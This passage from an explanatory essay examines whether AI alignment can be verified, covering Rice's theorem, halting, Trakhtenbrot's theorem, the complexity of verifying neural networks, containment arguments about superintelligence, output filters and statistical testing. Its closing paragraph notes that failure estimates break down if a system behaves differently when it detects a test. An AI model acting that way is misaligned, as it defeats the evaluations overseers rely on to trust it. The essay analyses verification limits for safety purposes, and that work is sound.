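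### Why halting is not enough

Melo and colleagues claim that if a system's halting is decidable, its alignment is too. This is true if the inputs have a fixed length, because a verifier can then run the system on all 2^L inputs of L bits and apply J to each output. Melo and colleagues assume a fixed length when they discuss neural networks, but not in their general claim.

If inputs can be of any length, alignment can be undecidable even for programs that always finish quickly. Suppose the program from the first section, which runs a program B on y for n steps when given an input of n digits, answers "harmful" if B has halted by then and "fine" otherwise, and that J rejects only "harmful". The program is then aligned if and only if B never halts on y, so no verifier can correctly decide whether every program of this kind is aligned.

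Requiring a system to halt still helps, because if the system isn't aligned, testing one input after another will eventually reveal a failure. But without a proof, no number of successful tests can confirm that the system will never fail. Limiting the length of inputs makes an exhaustive test possible in principle, but there are about 10^301 inputs of 1,000 bits.

### Speed and secrecy

Step 4 assumes that alignment depends only on the function a program computes. Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that many qualities we want in AI systems depend on more than this function. Fox defines a "trait" as any set of Turing machines. Rice's theorem applies only to semantic traits, which include either all or none of the machines that compute any given function.

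Fox imagines a self-driving bus with twenty schoolchildren on board and less than a second to choose between driving off a cliff, hitting a cyclist and colliding with a car. A program that takes an hour to find the best answer computes the right function, but Fox wouldn't call it moral. Secrecy can also depend on how a program works. A program might write a secret into memory, erase it and return an answer that doesn't reveal it, but anyone watching the memory could still learn the secret.

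A limit on running time always makes a trait non-semantic, because pointless loops can slow down any program without changing its output. Fox uses this point to criticise a 2021 paper by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, which argued that no procedure can guarantee that a superintelligent machine will do no harm. If being harmless or moral is not a semantic trait, Rice's theorem doesn't prove that it is undecidable.

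Fox is right about this, but also acknowledges that non-semantic traits can be undecidable. The program that runs B for n steps illustrates this. Suppose a machine counts as moral if it finishes within some generous time limit and never answers "harmful". This program always meets the limit, so it is moral if and only if B never halts on y. A speed requirement therefore doesn't make morality decidable, because a verifier still has to check the answers.

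Fox also proves that some non-semantic traits are undecidable. The theorem covers traits that include every machine for certain functions, plus a finite number of other machines. If a program could decide such a trait, it could use a table to exclude the extra machines and so decide a semantic trait, which Rice's theorem shows is impossible. Fox suggests that this theorem might one day show that being a moral machine is undecidable, but also conjectures that all moral machines run within a time limit. If so, the theorem can't apply, because every moral machine has slower equivalents that exceed the limit. The trait would then never include every machine for any function.

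### Two heating controllers

A proof about one program can cover infinitely many inputs. Suppose a heating controller must never set a temperature below 5 degrees or above 30. One program takes any requested temperature x and returns 5 if x is below 5, 30 if x is above 30, and x itself otherwise. These three cases cover every number, and the result is within the limits in each. The program is therefore safe by this standard for every request, although nobody could test them all. Melo and colleagues use the same kind of function to keep a network's output between 0 and 1, where the output is the network's confidence that an image shows a cat.

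Suppose a controller receives an even number greater than 2 and tries all pairs of smaller primes. It returns 20 if some pair adds up to the number and 100 if none does. It always halts, because there are finitely many pairs to try, but it stays within the limits for every input if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Nobody has found an input that makes it return 100 or proved that none exists.

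The safety of this one controller is a single question, which a proof of Goldbach's conjecture would settle, so Rice's theorem isn't the reason for this uncertainty. A similar controller could return 100 if the nth text on a list is a proof of a contradiction in ZF, and 20 otherwise. As with the machine that searches for such a contradiction, if ZF is consistent, it can't prove that this second controller is safe.

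We can easily make the Goldbach controller safe without settling the conjecture by passing its output to the first program. If the controller ever returned 100, the first program would change this to 30. We still don't know whether the combined controller will ever return 30, but we can prove that it stays within the limits.

### Arbitrary programs and particular systems

Step 5 concerns a verifier that has to handle every program, but engineers usually want to verify a particular system they have designed. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, makes this objection to Alfonseca and colleagues. Its example is a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops, whose behaviour is easy to predict. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.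 Engineers have proved that an entire operating system correctly implements its specification.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection. They assume that a superintelligent machine might run arbitrary programs as part of its work, so predicting its behaviour would require predicting what those programs do. This is a serious reply, because a single system can face infinitely many cases. For example, no method can determine, for every program someone might load onto an ordinary computer, whether the computer will do something harmful while running it.

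CSER answers that designers can build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and that solving the problems people care about doesn't require it to. A person with pencil and paper could carry out any program too, but the programs people choose to carry out are not arbitrary. Designers could also limit how long the system can run any program. A monitor could then run each program for that long in isolation before deciding whether to let it affect anything else.

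CSER also claims that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. Antihydra and the other unresolved six-state machines are a partial counterexample, because they turned up in a search through all small machines and nobody designed them to be difficult. But nobody knows whether their behaviour is unpredictable in principle, and they are a tiny minority of the machines in that search. CSER accepts that complex software can be hard to predict in practice and may have dangerous unintended effects.

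The argument from arbitrary programs continues to appear in new forms. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa et al., 2026) uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. A system that can run any program is hard to predict on some inputs, but it may still be predictable on the inputs it actually receives. For example, a computer that can run any program is predictable while it runs the first heating controller.

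### All relevant situations

The LessWrong commenter milanrosko objects that people who say "we only need it for the systems we build" avoid the quantifier in Rice's theorem without explaining how to verify even one system. Designers want to know that an agent will behave well in all relevant situations, so they have to define which situations are relevant and what counts as behaving well. If they include every situation that could matter, they may bring back the worst cases. If that happens, they have to weaken the guarantee or restrict the situations further, and the restricted set may no longer match the world they had in mind.

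milanrosko also claims that designers who don't define these things have only moved the diagonal argument, not escaped it. This goes too far. The diagonal argument needs an infinite family of programs or inputs that a single method must sort correctly. "Does this agent behave well in every situation?" is one question, even if there are infinitely many situations, and a general proof may answer it, as with the first heating controller. "In which situations does this agent behave well?" is an infinite family of questions. It can be undecidable if the agent's behaviour depends on arbitrary programs in its surroundings.

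The objection about the world is stronger. The proof about the heating controller shows that the program never returns a number above 30, but the room can still overheat if the valve sticks or someone lights a fire. Proving that the room stays cool enough would require a model of the valve, the room and the weather, and the proof would be only as reliable as the model.

Großmann makes the same point about Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal that David Dalrymple and colleagues published in 2024. It combines a model of the world, a specification of what is safe, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee. Großmann accepts this as a different route to safety, but notes that the guarantee depends on the model and the specification, and that it is hard to model an open and changing environment accurately enough. Bridge engineers also rely on models, but they usually know much more about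 the loads on a bridge than anyone knows about the situations a general-purpose AI system will meet.

### All finite configurations

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita argues that we can't avoid undecidability by considering only finite systems, even though every actual computer is finite. The argument uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950.

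The theorem is about finite structures, which are finite sets of objects with relations between them. A finite network of computers is an example, with "is connected to" as the relation. Sentences of first-order logic describe such structures by combining the relations with words such as "and" and "not" and phrases such as "for every object" and "there is an object". "Every computer is connected to some other computer" is true of some networks and false of others. Trakhtenbrot proved that no program can list exactly the sentences that are true in every finite structure.

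The proof is a reduction from the halting problem:

1. For any Turing machine M, write a sentence S that describes a complete run of M. It states that the moments of the run form a sequence, that M begins in its starting state, that each step follows M's table, and that M reaches its halting state.
2. If M halts, the record of its run is a finite structure in which S is true. If M never halts, S is false in every finite structure.
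3. So "not S" is true in every finite structure exactly if M never halts.
4. A program that listed all sentences of this kind would eventually confirm every case in which a machine never halts. Since halting itself is semi-decidable, the halting problem would then be decidable.

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a verifier can check a safety property of one fixed finite configuration by exhaustive search. But by Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no verifier can determine for every safety property whether it holds in all finite configurations. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that the proposal by Melo and colleagues moves the difficulty rather than removing it, because a general AI system needs a guarantee that covers any configuration it may later have.

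The theorem shows that verification can be undecidable even when every configuration is finite. But it is about the infinite family of all first-order sentences, and a particular safety property may still have a proof that covers every finite configuration. The argument about the first heating controller, for example, applies to computers of any size. If a guarantee only has to cover configurations up to some fixed size, there are finitely many of them, though usually far too many to check one at a time.

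Gumbau Mezquita states that checking even a single fixed structure is PSPACE-hard in the worst case if the safety properties come from a sufficiently expressive logic. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computation takes. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for any PSPACE-hard problem.

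If this belief is correct, some properties can't be checked in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Gumbau Mezquita claims that checking them must therefore take at least exponential time, but that doesn't follow, because there are growth rates between the two.

### Verifying neural networks

Much of today's AI consists of neural networks, and researchers have studied how hard they are to verify. Each unit in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A typical verification question is whether any input within a given range leads to a forbidden output. According to Großmann, Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that even simple questions about these networks are NP-complete.

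If we know which units have positive totals, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, and standard methods can quickly check whether it allows a forbidden output. The difficulty is that a network with only 100 units has about 10^30 possible patterns of positive and non-positive totals. Melo and colleagues suggest going through the regions of inputs in which the network is linear, instead of through all inputs. This can save a lot of work because many patterns never occur, but in the worst case there are still too many regions to check.

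Großmann also describes Ayushi Agarwal's (2026) finding that deciding whether a system satisfies a non-trivial alignment property on all its inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward networks, in which information passes through the layers once, and undecidable for systems that can carry out any computation. Agarwal also found that a finite number of observations can't in general certify such a property when the range of possible inputs is unlimited. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, can be harder to verify than feed-forward networks. Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved that verifying even simple properties of one idealised type of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that the properties are decidable but the memory required grows exponentially in the worst case.

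A decidable problem about networks can become undecidable when the network runs in a loop. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that a ReLU network with layers only four units wide can simulate any Turing machine if its output repeatedly becomes its next input. Three of the four numbers carry out the simulation, and the fourth never decreases and stays at 0 exactly if the digits used in the simulation are a proper encoding. A verifier can analyse one pass through such a network, but no verifier can predict the long-run behaviour of all such networks. The simulation requires unlimited precision because it stores the machine's tape in the digits of numbers between 0 and 1. Real computers lack this precision because they round numbers and have only finitely many states.

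Großmann cautions that these are all worst-case results. They imply that a fast general procedure is unlikely or impossible, not that every restricted system or every property is hard to verify. Großmann adds that worst cases are the right ones to study if someone asks for a general guarantee. That is fair for a method that must certify any network it receives. But designers can choose a network that is easy to analyse, or put a simple filter around one that isn't, and then the worst case for all networks doesn't matter to them.

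### Settling for less than certainty

Step 5 doesn't rule out a verifier that sometimes answers "unknown". A regulator who rejected every system that received this answer would also reject some aligned ones. How many depends on how good the verifier is and on whether developers design their systems to be easier to verify.

We can also estimate how often a system fails. If it produces no failures on 3 million inputs drawn at random from those it will receive in use, we can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in a million such inputs. J only has to judge the outputs in the sample, and we don't need a proof or an analysis of the program.

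Großmann objects that a very low failure rate may not be low enough. A system that is used a billion times a day and fails once in a million uses would fail 1,000 times a day. A single failure could also have much larger effects if the system can copy itself. Whether a failure rate is acceptable depends on the harm involved, since 1,000 bad film recommendations matter much less than 1,000 wrong doses of medicine.

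The estimate also becomes unreliable if people search for inputs that cause harm, or if the system behaves differently when it detects a test. A filter avoids this problem because it checks each output in actual use, but it can prevent a failure only if J recognises it before the output takes effect.
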